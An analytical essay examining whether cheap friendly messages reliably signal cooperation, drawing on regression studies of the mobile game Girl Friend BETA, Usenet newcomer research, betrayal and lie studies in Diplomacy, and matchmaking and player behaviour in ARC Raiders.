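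A group message was associated with about as much extra cooperation as 11 direct messages, which is not a lot if the group is large, since a group message can reach 49 people. The coefficient for direct messages is 49 times its standard error, compared with 17 times for group messages, which suggests that members differed much more in how many direct messages they sent. A difference of 100 direct messages corresponds to three times as much cooperation, but Takano and colleagues do not report how many messages a typical member sent, so it is hard to say how much two ordinary members would differ. The model also assumes that every message multiplies cooperation by the same factor, which may not hold for someone who sends hundreds.

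The results were different for the help that members received. A hundred direct messages were associated with about 5% more help, roughly the same as a single group message, while one cooperative act was associated with 11% more. Talkative members helped more and may have received help in return, but the small figures for messages already account for this because the regression holds the sender's own cooperation constant. Established members seem to have responded mainly to what a player did.

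Direct messages from established members may therefore be cues, which stay informative because they bring too little help to be worth copying. This explanation fits group messages less well, because they were associated with a noticeable increase in help.

The weakest results also need caution. The estimate of 1.0005 is only 2.3 times its standard error. The sample probably includes many players more than once, since it contains 80,880 relationships and the researchers counted only about 35,000 players in the last three days of the event. The regressions treat every relationship as independent, which would make the standard errors too small. After correcting for this, the link between direct messages and help received might no longer be statistically significant, though most of the links with cooperation given are strong enough that they probably still would be.

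### Who helps whom

The study of pairs can distinguish general friendliness from favouring a particular person, because it recorded who wrote to whom and who finished off enemies for whom. Takano and colleagues sampled 30,000 relationships from only the last three days of the event, since conditions in the game were unstable before that. Their model adjusted for each player's level, group size, differences between groups, and overall amounts of cooperation involving the two players.

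Take two members, Aya and Ben. Each message from Aya to Ben went with about 0.2% more cooperation by Ben towards Aya, and each cooperative act by Aya towards Ben went with about 1.2% more. But the messages that Ben sent to Aya had no significant link with how much Ben cooperated with her, and the estimate was slightly negative. (This assumes that the paper's notation for messages runs in the same direction as its notation for cooperation. Its own summary of the result is ambiguous.)

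So the fact that Ben had written to Aya would be weak evidence that he would help her in particular. This is consistent with the finding that talkative members cooperated more in general. If Ben writes to everyone and helps everyone, his messages reflect how cooperative he is in general, not a particular willingness to help the person he addresses. It would make more sense for Aya to count all of Ben's messages, which she can read on other players' profile pages, than only those he sent to her.

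Takano and colleagues also found that each additional group member was associated with about 10% less cooperation within a pair, and concluded that the effects of messages and past cooperation were stronger in smaller groups. The finding does not support that conclusion, because in a larger group each member's help is spread over more people, so any two members will cooperate less with each other even if messages matter just as much. Their model does not let the effect of messages vary with group size, so it cannot show that messages matter more in small groups. The question is important because several theories of honest signalling predict that free messages will be more reliable in small circles of regular partners.

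A further analysis covered calls for help against enemies that were still strong. Answering such a call earns the helper extra points whoever made it, so it is not a sacrifice. Players still answered more often when the caller had cooperated with them before, by about 0.7% for each cooperative act. Each message from the caller was associated with an increase of about the same size, and each message to the caller with a slightly larger one. When helping was a sacrifice, one cooperative act had been associated with as much extra help as nearly six messages. Players may find friendly messages enough to decide whom to help when helping benefits them anyway, and give more weight to past behaviour when it does not.

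Takano and colleagues suggest that these preferences work as a punishment for players who don't cooperate, because other members answer their calls last. If so, the punisher loses very little, since a member who ignores a defector's call can answer someone else's and earn the same bonus. This makes it much easier to explain why anyone would punish.

### How far the logs support the claim

Takano and colleagues conclude that the messages were reliable signals and that signals that take little effort to send "will be reliable in humans". Their models rule out some simpler explanations. The regression for cooperation given adjusts for attacks made and calls for help received, so the link between messages and cooperation is not just due to talkative players making more attacks or receiving more calls. Nor did the link arise only because messages and cooperation both became more common as the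 event went on. The other regression shows that the extra help given to senders of group messages was not simply repayment for their own cooperation.

Keenness is harder to rule out. A keen player may read the group's news, notice weakened enemies, say hello and collect the daily lottery points. The number of attacks measures only part of this keenness. If last blows happened at random, doubling the product of attacks and requests should double the number of last blows. In the fitted model, doubling it went with only 30% more, which suggests that the product is a rough measure of a player's opportunities. The regression also does not adjust for level or spending, although strong players are more likely to have their last blows counted as cooperation. If strong players also chat more, perhaps because they have played for longer, that would produce some of the link between chat and cooperation.

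Other findings from the game are consistent with this worry. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* (Takano, Wada and Fukuda, 2015), which covers the same three days as the study of pairs, reports that cooperators earned more event points than non-cooperators, even within groups that contained both. This is odd if cooperating means giving up points, unless cooperators are also the keener players. Takano and colleagues suggest that cooperators did better because they helped one another, and note that cooperators also earned more points per yen spent. But energy returns for free with time, so someone who logs in many times a day and buys little will also earn a lot of points per yen.

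A group that only wants to know whom to rely on doesn't need to know whether enthusiasm for the game explains the link between messages and cooperation. But the explanation matters for the larger claim about human signalling. If messages merely accompany enthusiasm, we learn little from them about how people keep free signals honest when others have a strong reason to fake them.

Differences between groups could also produce the link between messages and cooperation. Suppose everyone chats and five members cooperate in one group of ten, while nobody chats and one member cooperates in another group of ten. Across the two groups, half the talkers cooperate but only a tenth of the silent players do. Within either group, however, messages don't help identify the cooperators. Takano and colleagues say that their adjustment for attacks and requests controls for the group's effect. It controls for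 how active the group is, but two equally active groups can differ considerably in how much their members chat and help.

Cooperators may have clustered together only modestly. Takano and colleagues report that 817 of 2,500 sampled groups (33%) contained no cooperators, and they take this as evidence that cooperators gathered in certain groups. But groups averaged fewer than six players, and about 21% of players were cooperators, so chance alone would leave about 30% of groups of five, and 24% of groups of six, without any. Modest clustering would weaken the objection that messages merely indicate which groups are helpful. The same study found that cooperators left their groups more often than non-cooperators did, so the players who left were not mainly looking for new people to exploit.

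Nobody analysed what the messages said. The only description is in a footnote to the study of pairs, where Takano and colleagues remark that players tended to express "enthusiasm, acknowledgement, and encouragement". If that is right, few of the messages were promises, and a dislike of lying can't explain why messages were associated with cooperation. But players could also send a message to everyone who had joined the same fight, and 30 characters is enough to write "I'll finish this one". Such a message would be associated with cooperation because the others then know they can wait, and in this game the sender has no motive to lie. Practical messages like this could account for some of the link, but we can't tell how much from the message counts.

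All three researchers worked for CyberAgent, which developed and published the game. This gave them access to records that few outsiders could have obtained, but the company also had an interest in what they published. In the study of migration, they multiplied the point totals by an undisclosed constant "to hide secret information", which makes the work harder for others to check. There is no sign that the company's interest affected the results on messages, several of which give the argument little support, such as the finding that established members' forum posts did not attract help.

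The most serious problem is timing. Takano and colleagues counted messages and cooperation over the same 48 hours, so a message sent after a cooperative act counts as much as one sent before it. Some messages probably did come after, since "Acknowledgement" suggests that players thanked one another. A player who had just finished off an enemy might well have received thanks and replied. In that case the cooperation would have led to the message, and a member who read it would be learning about help the game had already shown on the screen.

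A signal is useful to a group only if it helps predict what the sender will do next. In the logs, established members who sent more messages over two days also cooperated more over the same two days. This pattern would fit if the messages were reliable signals, but also if they were thanks for cooperation that had already happened. The company could have partly separated these explanations with its existing records by testing whether messages in the first 24 hours predicted cooperation in the next 24, after adjusting for how much each player had cooperated on the first day.

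## Newcomers' first messages compared with those of established members

A newcomer's greeting should matter more than an established member's, because the group knows little else about the newcomer. Takano and colleagues made separate estimates for newcomers, which can be used to test this idea. Timing is also a slightly smaller problem with newcomers, because their exchanges with the group are at most two days old. An established member's message may belong to an exchange of thanks that began weeks ago.

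The table gives the rate ratios for both kinds of player.

| One more of these | Cooperation given, newcomers | Cooperation given, established | Cooperation received, newcomers | Cooperation received, established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.008 | 1.0005 |
| Group message | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Forum post | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.02 | No detectable effect |
| Cooperative act | Not in the model | Not in the model | 1.18 | 1.11 |

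For players who would each finish off two enemies in 48 hours without sending any messages, the model predicts 3.7 if a newcomer sends five direct messages and 2.1 if an established member does.

Takano and colleagues conclude that newcomers' messages indicate more cooperativeness than established members' messages do, and that starting a reciprocal relationship takes more help and more talk than keeping one going. They suggest that people use free messages to make strangers seem less of a risk. However, the group's members are also strangers to the newcomer, and the models include only the messages the newcomer sent, not those the members sent to the newcomer.

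The figures for help received also give only weak support to the idea that words are especially important at the start. Newcomers' cooperative acts, like their messages, brought more help than those of established members. A group message was associated with slightly more than half as much extra help as a cooperative act for newcomers, and slightly less than half as much for established members. So members may simply have responded more to anything a newcomer did. Direct messages fit the idea better, since it took about 21 of them to match the extra help associated with one cooperative act for a newcomer, and about 200 for an established member.

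### A missing term

The model of help received includes a separate term for being a newcomer, so newcomers can receive more or less help than established members regardless of what they send. The model of help given has no such term, so it predicts the same cooperation from silent newcomers and silent established members who have the same opportunities to help. If newcomers cooperate more whether or not they talk, the estimated effect of their messages on the help they give would be too large.

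An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that players send either one message or none, and that among both newcomers and established members, those who send a message cooperate 10% more than those who don't. Newcomers cooperate twice as much as established members, whether or not they send a message. Of the players who send nothing, 90 are established members and 10 are newcomers.

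| | Average cooperative acts, no message | Average cooperative acts, one message | True rate ratio | Rate ratio without a newcomer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Established members** | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| **Newcomers** | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

Without a newcomer term, the model gives all 100 silent players the same starting level, which is their average:

(90 × 2.0 + 10 × 4.0) ÷ 100 = 2.2

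Established members who send a message also average 2.2, so their messages seem to give the group no information. Newcomers who send a message average 4.4, so their messages seem to go with twice as much cooperation. An analyst who saw only these results would conclude that newcomers' messages reliably signal cooperation and that everyone else's are useless.

Takano and colleagues found that cooperators left their groups more often than other players did, so newcomers probably cooperated more than established members. If so, the true contrast is smaller than the published one, though it would be larger if newcomers cooperated less.

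The published coefficients imply that a newcomer who sends five direct messages and one group message cooperates about 2.2 times as much as an established member who sends the same. If typical newcomers sent about that many messages, and cooperated only about twice as much as established members for reasons unrelated to messages, most of the contrast could come from the missing term.

Takano and colleagues included the term in the other model, and it is unclear why they left it out of this one. The numbering of the coefficients in the published equation jumps from 1 to 4, so an earlier version may have had more terms. Anyone with the data could add the term and check whether the contrast remains. Until someone does, the best evidence that newcomers' messages differ is the contrast in help received, which is much less striking.

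### A 140-fold difference

The model of help received predicts how often other members cooperated with a player. Its coefficient for newcomers is 4.95, which corresponds to a rate ratio of about 140. Taken literally, this means that a newcomer who had sent no messages and helped nobody received about 140 times as much help as an established member who had done the same, with the day, the number of attacks by other members and the number of requests the player made held constant. Takano and colleagues write that the coefficient shows that "newcomers tended to cooperate more than existing group members", but the model does not predict how often players cooperated with others.

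Groups may well be generous to newcomers, but a 140-fold difference is hard to believe. If others finished off one enemy for the established member in 48 hours, they would finish off 140 for the newcomer, or about one every 21 minutes.

The researchers may have measured opportunities differently for the two groups, which could explain the figure. If the counts of attacks and requests covered the whole fortnight for established members but only 48 hours for newcomers, each count would be about seven times too high for established members. Because the model multiplies the two counts, this alone would make newcomers appear to receive about 21 times as much help as they should.

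Players who made no requests are another possible source. The model uses the logarithm of the product, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers had to drop these players or replace the zero with a small number, but they do not say which they did. If they used 0.001, the model would predict about 220 times less help for a product of zero than for a product of one. It would then need a very large correction for newcomers who were too shy to ask for help but received some anyway.

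Both explanations are guesses. But if the model measures newcomers' opportunities badly, its estimates of their messages' effects may also be wrong, because more active players have more chances both to send messages and to receive help.

### Why newcomers' messages might really be different

Suppose that the contrast survives a better model. At least five explanations are possible, and the company's logs could help to separate them.

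| Explanation | What the logs should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| A first message carries more news, because the group knows nothing else about the sender | The link between messages and help received weakens as members watch the newcomer play, and is weak from the start for someone rejoining a former group |
| Keen players choose to move, and they both talk and help | The contrast shrinks for players who moved only because their old group broke up |
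| Groups admit promising applicants | The contrast is large in groups that reject many applicants and small in groups that accept everyone |
| Members test newcomers, who behave well while others are watching | Newcomers talk and help less after the first few days, and their early messages do not predict their later help |
| Each further message tells the group less, and established members send more of them | The contrast disappears among players who sent the same small number of messages |

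Bayes' rule implies that a newcomer's first message should change a group's estimate more than the same message from a member the group already trusts. In the earlier example, a greeting raised the estimated chance that a complete stranger would cooperate from 50% to 67%. The same greeting would raise it only from 95% to about 97% for an established member.

This could explain why newcomers' messages were associated with more help from others, but not why they were associated with more help from the newcomers themselves. What members already know affects how they respond to a greeting, but not how much its sender cooperates. The largest contrasts in the table are in cooperation given, so they need a different explanation.

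Keenness could supply one if it varies more among newcomers than among established members. Some people join a group and then lose interest. *Beyond Information* (Kraut, Wang and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which 68% of newcomers to groups on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, were never seen again after their first post. A player who joins a group in Girl Friend BETA and then stops playing sends no messages and finishes off no enemies. If such players were common among newcomers, a message would mainly show that its sender was still playing. The adjustment for attacks and requests should remove only some of this effect.

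Newcomers were common. Takano and colleagues counted 7,863 of 35,071 players who changed groups in the last three days of the event alone. Some of them may have changed groups often and already learned that people respond well to a friendly greeting.

Selection by the groups themselves is a less promising explanation. If the administrators who accept applicants are good at spotting cooperators, newcomers will cooperate more on average, but they will also differ less in how much they cooperate. Careful admission should therefore weaken the true link between newcomers' messages and their cooperation. It could still make the published link look stronger, because the model has no newcomer term to account for their higher average cooperation.

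Testing would matter most to a group deciding whom to trust. Members might leave a weakened enemy alone to see whether the newcomer finishes it off, and a newcomer who suspects this has good reason to be helpful and friendly for a couple of days. Friendly messages would then coincide with cooperation during those days but be of little use for predicting behavior over the following month. A liar who moves from group to group could pass a two-day test and leave before anyone noticed a change in their behavior.

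The published results give some support to the explanation that each additional message gives the group less information. Suppose that everyone cooperates 10% more each time their number of messages doubles. For a newcomer who has sent one message, a second message is associated with 10% more cooperation. An established member who has sent 50 needs another 50 for the same increase, or about 0.2% per message. A model that assumes the same percentage increase for every message would show a steep effect for newcomers and a shallow one for established members, even though both follow the same pattern.

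The standard errors are a clue to whether established members sent more messages than newcomers. In the model of help given, the newcomers' standard error is 1.6 times the established members' for group messages, 3.0 times for forum posts and 3.9 times for direct messages. If the only difference were that the sample contained fewer newcomers, these ratios should be similar. The higher ratios for forum posts and direct messages suggest that established members varied much more than newcomers in how many of these they sent, probably because some established members sent a great many.

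The gap between newcomers and established members follows the same order. The newcomers' coefficient is about 3 times the established members' for group messages, 4 times for forum posts and 11 times for direct messages. With only three kinds of message, the match could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if heavy senders made each message from an established member look less informative.

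### Introductions in other online groups

Researchers have studied first messages more directly in discussion groups, where they could read what newcomers wrote. In *Membership Claims and Requests*, Burke, Kraut and Joyce (2010) used machine learning to sort about 12,000 newcomers' messages to 99 Usenet groups. They looked for newcomers who said they had been following the group, described what they had in common with its members, or asked for information. One woman did all three when she told a breast cancer group that she had been reading it for a few weeks, described her test results and asked what the members thought. She received five replies, in forums where about 40% of messages that could start a conversation get none.

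In the logs, all three kinds of statement were correlated with more replies. Burke and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they reposted old messages with such statements added or removed. Specific requests and claims to have followed the group both increased the number of replies. Describing a shared identity had no effect, so its correlation with replies in the logs did not reflect an effect of the words themselves. No similar experiment has tested the link between messages and help received in Girl Friend BETA.

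The evidence on requests is mixed, because requests did not increase replies in an earlier pair of reposting experiments, reported in *Introductions and Requests* (Burke, Joyce and colleagues, 2007). Mentioning a history with the group increased replies in both papers.

That result casts doubt on the idea that groups respond to introductions because the introductions are honest. Anyone can write "I've been reading this group for weeks", and readers can't check whether it is true. When the experimenters added such a claim to a message, it was presumably false, yet it still brought more replies. A newcomer who wants attention therefore has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true.

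Replying to a worried stranger is a small act of help, so these experiments come close to measuring how much cooperation a person receives. But the researchers counted replies without assessing how helpful they were, and the experiments could not show whether newcomers who introduce themselves go on to help others.

Kraut and colleagues followed 28,869 newcomers to 98 Usenet groups over 22 months. Groups were more willing to respond to newcomers who introduced themselves or had already replied to other people's messages. As in the mobile game, both friendly words and useful acts were associated with a better reception. Kraut and colleagues also studied how members responded to newcomers, which the study of the game did not. Newcomers' relationships with a group developed better when members replied in welcoming language. Kraut and colleagues theorize that signals matter most early on, while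 the newcomer and the group are still judging each other. However, their study measured replies and continued participation rather than cooperation, and many people stay in a group without helping anyone.

Some features of a first message may be harder to fake than a greeting. A newcomer who already writes like a regular, for example, has probably spent time reading the group or a similar one. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, modelled Reddit comments as a mixture of a community's own vocabulary and vocabulary that users brought from communities they had visited. They counted people as newcomers for their first five comments. In seven of the nine communities they examined closely, newcomers used less of the community's own vocabulary than long-time users did.

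Members could therefore notice this difference, and a newcomer who sounds like a regular might seem to have put in the effort to learn. But Koshy and colleagues measured only word use, not whether newcomers who sound like regulars cooperate more or whether members treat them better. Of these studies of newcomers, only the mobile game study measured how much the newcomers themselves cooperated.

### Quick messages and new relationships

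Takano's later work offers a reason why quick messages might suit newcomers in particular. Takano (2017), in *Two Types of Social Grooming Methods*, analysed 13 sets of data on contact between people, and between baboons, using the equation

C = N*m*ᵃ

Here C is the total effort an individual puts into contact, N is the number of others contacted, and *m* is the average number of days of contact with each. The exponent *a* shows how many relationships someone has to give up to make the rest stronger. If C is 60, someone can have one day of contact with each of 60 people, whatever *a* is. With ten days of contact each, the same person can keep up with about 9 people when *a* is 0.8, 6 when it is 1, and only 2 when it is 1.5.

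Takano calls contact "elaborate" if *a* is below 1 and "lightweight" if it is above 1. Face-to-face conversation and baboon grooming were elaborate, while Twitter and e-mail were lightweight. The category depends on more than the medium, since text messages counted as elaborate in a community of young families but lightweight in a student dormitory.

Takano and Fukuda (2018), in *Limitations of Time Resources in Human Relationships Determine Social Structures*, found that *a* was above 1 in all six communication systems they studied, and that people communicated more per day with those they were closer to. They infer that people use lightweight contact to start new relationships and maintain weak ones, and elaborate contact to maintain strong ones. Lightweight contact fits a newcomer in a mobile game, whose relationships with the group are usually all new.

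But Takano also suggests that people use elaborate contact to get cooperation and lightweight contact to get information. This is hard to reconcile with Girl Friend BETA, where messages of 30 characters or fewer were associated with more help, especially for newcomers. Neither dataset includes a measure of cooperation, so neither can show which view is right. Perhaps quick messages are enough to win the small favours a game requires, but people want more from a friend before making a serious sacrifice.

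The simulation in *Evolution of Human-like Social Grooming Strategies regarding Richness and Group Size* (Takano and Ichinose, 2017) assumes a link between contact and cooperation. Each cooperator helps a fixed number of individuals, choosing those who have contacted it most. Individuals can make contact without ever helping anyone, so the simulation cannot show whether their messages are honest. It also gives no special weight to a first message, so a stranger who sends a single greeting gets no help from a cooperator who already has enough regular contacts.

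In the simulation, individuals who spread their contact over many weak relationships did best when cooperators had plenty of help to give, while those who concentrated on a few strong relationships did better when help was scarce. If the same is true of the game, a newcomer's greetings should bring the most help in groups whose members have attacks to spare, and very little in groups where everyone is short of energy and already has favourites.

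## Friendly words and betrayal in other online games

In Girl Friend BETA, a player who leaves a weakened enemy to someone else saves one attack and delays the others a little. Friendly messages could be honest there because players gain so little by lying. Diplomacy, a board game that people also play online, is a harder test of whether such messages can be trusted, because anyone who wants to win outright will probably have to attack an ally at some point.

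In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power from 1901 onwards and compete for territory. Every season they talk, mostly in private pairs, and then all submit their orders at the same time. The larger force wins each battle, with no dice involved. One player's army can support another player's attack, so a player without allies rarely gets far. But promises of support aren't binding, and an ally who breaks one can invade before the victim can react. Allies can share a victory, though winning alone brings more prestige.

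### Warm words before an attack

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. In one game, Germany proposed a detailed joint campaign to its long-standing ally Austria. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", thanked Germany warmly, and immediately invaded German territory.

To find out whether this was typical, the researchers counted supporting another player's army as a friendly act, and invading a player or supporting that player's enemy as a hostile one. Two players had a stable friendship if they had returned each other's support over at least three seasons. A betrayal occurred when a stable friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was the player who committed the first.

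The longer a friendship had lasted, the less likely it was to end, with the chance falling from 35% after two seasons to 23% after ten or more. To keep this from distorting the results, the researchers paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim was still helping the betrayer.

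| Cue | Pattern in friendships that ended in betrayal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentences | The betrayer wrote more of them than a matched player in a lasting friendship | 0.001 |
| Number of messages | The two partners sent unequal numbers | Below 0.001 |
| Words about future plans | The betrayer used fewer than the victim | 0.03 |
| Politeness | The betrayer was more polite than the victim | 0.09 |

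The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the cue had nothing to do with betrayal. Niculae and colleagues examined about 16 cues, so roughly one would fall below 0.05 by luck. The result for positive sentences is strong enough that it is probably not due to luck, but the results for planning and politeness may be. The researchers do not report which partner sent more messages, so their results can't be compared directly with the message counts from the mobile game.

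Betrayers wrote positive sentences at a higher rate than loyal allies did, so a warm sentence from an ally should slightly lower the estimated chance that the ally will stay loyal. Both allies have reason to sound friendly, but the one planning an attack has the stronger reason. This finding applies only to players who have already helped each other for several seasons. At the start of the game, warm words might still help a player tell a likely ally from an enemy.

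Niculae and colleagues speculate that betrayers overcompensate for what they are about to do. A more innocent explanation is that a player whose armies are doing well has reason to be cheerful and is also in a good position to attack an ally. The researchers deliberately left positions on the board out of their analysis, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the planning result is real, it fits the theory that promises are more reliable than pleasantries. When a player proposes taking Holland next year and Munich soon after, the ally can compare that plan with the next set of orders. A player who intends to betray an ally may prefer to stay vague, or may just have less to plan.

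### How much the words help a victim

Niculae and colleagues also tested whether a statistical model could use these cues to predict betrayal. They gave it 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted. The model was right for 57% of the seasons, compared with 52% for guessing "lasting" every time.

The researchers describe this as better than the human players, whose performance they put at chance level. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because of how they chose the cases. They included only victims who were still supporting the betrayer, so none had acted on a suspicion. A player who foresaw an attack and struck first would appear in the data as the betrayer. Supporting an ally also doesn't prove complete trust. A player who thinks there is a one in three chance of betrayal may still need the ally's army this season.

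For friendships that ended in betrayal, a second model predicted whether each season was the one just before the last friendly act or an earlier one. Seasons of the first kind made up 14% of the total. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of these seasons it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.31. Flagging every season would score about 0.25, so this gain was small too.

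As the attack approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests. This reverses the earlier difference in politeness, so a player would need to know how near the attack was to interpret a partner's politeness. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a partner's requests and plans put pressure on the friendship. The victims may also have sensed that something was wrong and tried to repair it, in which case they were less oblivious than the researchers suppose.

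### Lies that players marked themselves

Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected a more direct measure of honesty than tone. In 12 games of Diplomacy, senders marked their own messages as true or false, and receivers marked which ones they believed. *PU-Lie* (2025), a study of how to detect the lies by computer, reports a total of 17,289 messages, about 4.5% of them deceptive.

Even in a game famous for treachery, players considered more than 95% of their messages to be true. Betrayal can still be frequent, because a betrayer needs only a few lies at the right moment, and earlier honest messages can make those lies easier to believe. In one message marked as a lie, a player running Italy wrote, "I believe every single message I've sent you all game has been truth".

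Many of the lies were about something other than the sender's next move. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), researchers sorted the lies into categories. "Deceptive moves", the kind they most wanted to detect, made up less than 1.7% of all messages, or, on these figures, fewer than two in five lies.

Lies are hard to detect when they make up less than 5% of messages. A program that labels every message true will be right more than 95% of the time but catch no lies. Suppose a detector catches half of the lies and wrongly flags only 5% of the true messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it will flag about 23 of the 45 lies and 48 of the 955 true messages, so about two thirds of the messages it flags will be true. *PU-Lie* compared seven models and tried to account for the fact that some messages not marked as lies may still be lies.

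*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared a sample of the players' marks with experts' judgements and found that people are not good at spotting the lies either. Its examples also show that players can break promises they marked as true. In one, Germany asked France to keep out of Burgundy, and France replied, "Yes, we can do that." The French player marked this as true, then moved into Burgundy. The player may have meant it and changed plans later.

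The distinction hardly matters for Germany, which faced the same army either way, but it matters for theories of honest signalling. A dislike of lying might stop a player from making a promise she intends to break, but only a dislike of breaking promises would stop her from changing her mind the next day.

Counting broken promises with software causes the opposite mistake. In another exchange, Italy agreed to do something only if its army lost a battle in Serbia. The software wrongly classified this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a deception when Italy did not go there. A study that linked messages to later acts this way would make players look less honest than they were.

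### Calling "Peaceful!" to an armed stranger

Diplomacy players deal with each other for a whole game, but two strangers in the shooting game ARC Raiders may meet for a minute and never again. The game was released in October 2025 (Connolly, 2026, *ARC Raiders Rolls Out Plans for PvE Toggle*). Players search a ruined landscape for valuables, fight robots and try to get out alive. Anyone who dies before escaping loses everything they were carrying, and another player can take it. Players can hear anyone speaking nearby, so strangers can talk before either of them fires.

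ARC Raiders has become known for its friendliness, although models of cheap talk between selfish players would predict that nobody should believe what the others say. 80 Level's *ARC Raiders Players Are Choosing Cooperation over Conflict* repeats figures that the developer, Embark Studios, gave to The Guardian. More than 95% of players use the voice chat, and some shout "Peaceful!" when they meet someone. About one in five have never killed another player, and half have done so fewer than ten times. Two weeks after release, PC Gamer's *Over half of Arc Raiders players on Steam* reported that 19% of players on Steam had never killed another player.

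Such totals probably include people who have hardly played, and someone with nine killings could have betrayed nine people. They also give no reason to think that talkative players are more peaceful. According to PC Gamer's *About 30% of Arc Raiders players focus on PvE*, Embark also said that roughly 30% of players focus on fighting other people. If fewer than 5% of all players never use voice chat, then at least 25 of every 30 fighters use it. Learning that a stranger uses voice chat can therefore lower the chance that he is a fighter from 30% to no lower than 26%, and any further evidence has to come from what he says or how he says it.

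Players' anecdotes are mixed. A writer for PC Gamer who had been shot three times talked his attacker out of killing him. Another player, quoted in the same article, found people surprisingly helpful but had still been betrayed and shot on sight. The writer's escape is evidence that a plea can change what the listener does, but it doesn't show whether people who plead are trustworthy.

Betrayal may also be less rewarding than it seems. Embark Studios' *We're testing a PvE Toggle* (2026) reports that friendly players escape with their loot more often and earn more than others. (PvE, or "player versus environment", means players fight only computer-controlled enemies.) The A.V. Club's *Criminologists baffled by Arc Raiders players' behavior* adds that robbing people is less rewarding than in many similar games because some of the easiest weapons to get are already powerful. It also says that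 a stranger is useful when robots attack. When Embark introduced a huge robot called the Matriarch, its executive producer saw everyone on one server stop shooting each other within 30 seconds. "Don't shoot, help me" is easy to believe in that situation because both players want the same thing.

Marathon is similar to ARC Raiders but has a very different reputation. The A.V. Club describes its players as ruthless, even after the developer began rewarding people for escaping alongside strangers, and attributes the contrast to the design and stories of the two games. The games may also have attracted different people. ARC Raiders did not seem friendly from the start either. PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders design director says players 'never worked together' in testing* reports that the friendly groups emerged only later. By contrast, PC Gamer recalls that DayZ, an older survival game, was friendly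 while only New Zealanders could play and became full of robbery and torture once it opened to everyone. This would fit the idea that talk is more trustworthy in a small pool of people, but it is one writer's half-joking recollection.

### Who hears the plea

Players of ARC Raiders can easily overestimate how much their words achieve, because Embark uses software to choose whom they meet. In PC Gamer's *Your bloodlust does have consequences in Arc Raiders*, the studio's art director confirmed that "we do analyse behaviour and match accordingly". The reporter had mostly been peaceful when playing alone, then killed another player. After that, strangers shot on sight, leaving nobody to talk to. The reporter got back to friendly company after about 15 matches of refusing to shoot and complaining about the fighting in surveys.

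Embark refined the system several times in 2026. In May it reduced the effect of self-defence on a player's rating. In early July it began tracking behaviour separately for people playing alone, in pairs and in threes (Berlik, 2026, *Duża zmiana w ARC Raiders. Matchmaking będzie śledził sposób rozgrywki*). Later that month it gave play style more weight, which made waits slightly longer (Kapusta, 2026, *ARC Raiders modyfikuje system dobierania graczy. Twórcy odpowiadają na opinie społeczności*). On 28 July, GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official* reported a trial in which only fights that players choose to start would count.

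When a computer sorts friendly and hostile players into separate matches, this assortment can make an uninformative message look reliable. In an invented example, 100 players are in friendly matches, where 90% hold their fire, and 100 are in hostile matches, where 20% do. Players shout "Peaceful!" more often in friendly matches, but within each kind of match, those who shout are no more likely to hold their fire than those who stay silent. Across all 200 players, those who shout still hold their fire more often, because more of them are in friendly matches.

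| | Players who shout | Of these, hold their fire | Silent players | Of these, hold their fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly matches** | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| **Hostile matches** | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| **All matches** | 110 | 78 (71%) | 90 | 32 (36%) |

Across all the matches combined, players who shout are twice as likely to hold their fire. To a player who doesn't know which kind of match she is in, the first shout she hears suggests that it is a friendly one. After she has met a few people, she will know which kind it is anyway, and she will learn nothing from further shouts about the individuals who make them. Differences between groups could have produced the link in Girl Friend BETA in the same way.

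The players who shout are also likely to misjudge how much their words help. Most of them are in friendly matches, where nine out of ten listeners wouldn't have fired anyway, but someone who calls "Don't shoot!" and survives will naturally give the words some of the credit.

The matching may also make talk more honest. A player who says "friendly" and then shoots is rated as more aggressive and matched with players who are more aggressive. If the reporter's experience is typical, one killing leads to about 15 matches with such players. Victims don't have to do anything to impose this penalty, which avoids the usual puzzle of why anyone would bother to punish a liar. Under the July trial, honest players who shoot back also avoid the penalty.

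But the rating depends on fights, not on what players say. A robber who shoots in silence should get the same rating as one who first promises peace, so the system discourages attacks but adds no penalty for lying. Players who enjoy fighting may not mind playing with other fighters. A clever liar might also be able to provoke a stranger into firing first.

### A week without player combat

From 13 to 20 October 2026, Embark let players choose a version of the game in which they could not hurt each other. Before the trial, it had classified 37% of players as friendly, 27% as mixed and 34% as mainly interested in fighting people. If all the friendly players had left the ordinary game, fighters would have gone from about 35% to 56% of the players there. Messages in the ordinary game would then have become less trustworthy, even if no one had changed how they talked or behaved.

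Embark Studios' *PvE is returning to Topside* (2026) reports that nearly half of all matches that week were played in the version without player combat, but most players used it for a calmer match and then went back to the ordinary game. Many players noticed that ordinary matches became more aggressive, and Embark's data showed the same. The studio thinks some of this was due to novelty. Still, the trial supports the idea that much of the safety in ordinary matches depends on who is in them. Players may also have changed their behaviour, since people who expect hostile company may shoot sooner.

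Unexpectedly, players in the trial reported that they had less reason to talk to each other without the threat of attack, and some meetings turned into competitions for loot. Some players pushed others off ledges, blocked exits or grabbed the rewards from robots they hadn't helped to destroy. This suggests that much of the friendly talk in the ordinary game is a way of negotiating safety, and that players who don't shoot are not always cooperative in other ways. Embark plans to bring the mode back permanently on 8 December under the name "Ceasefire", with changes that make it harder to push or block people.

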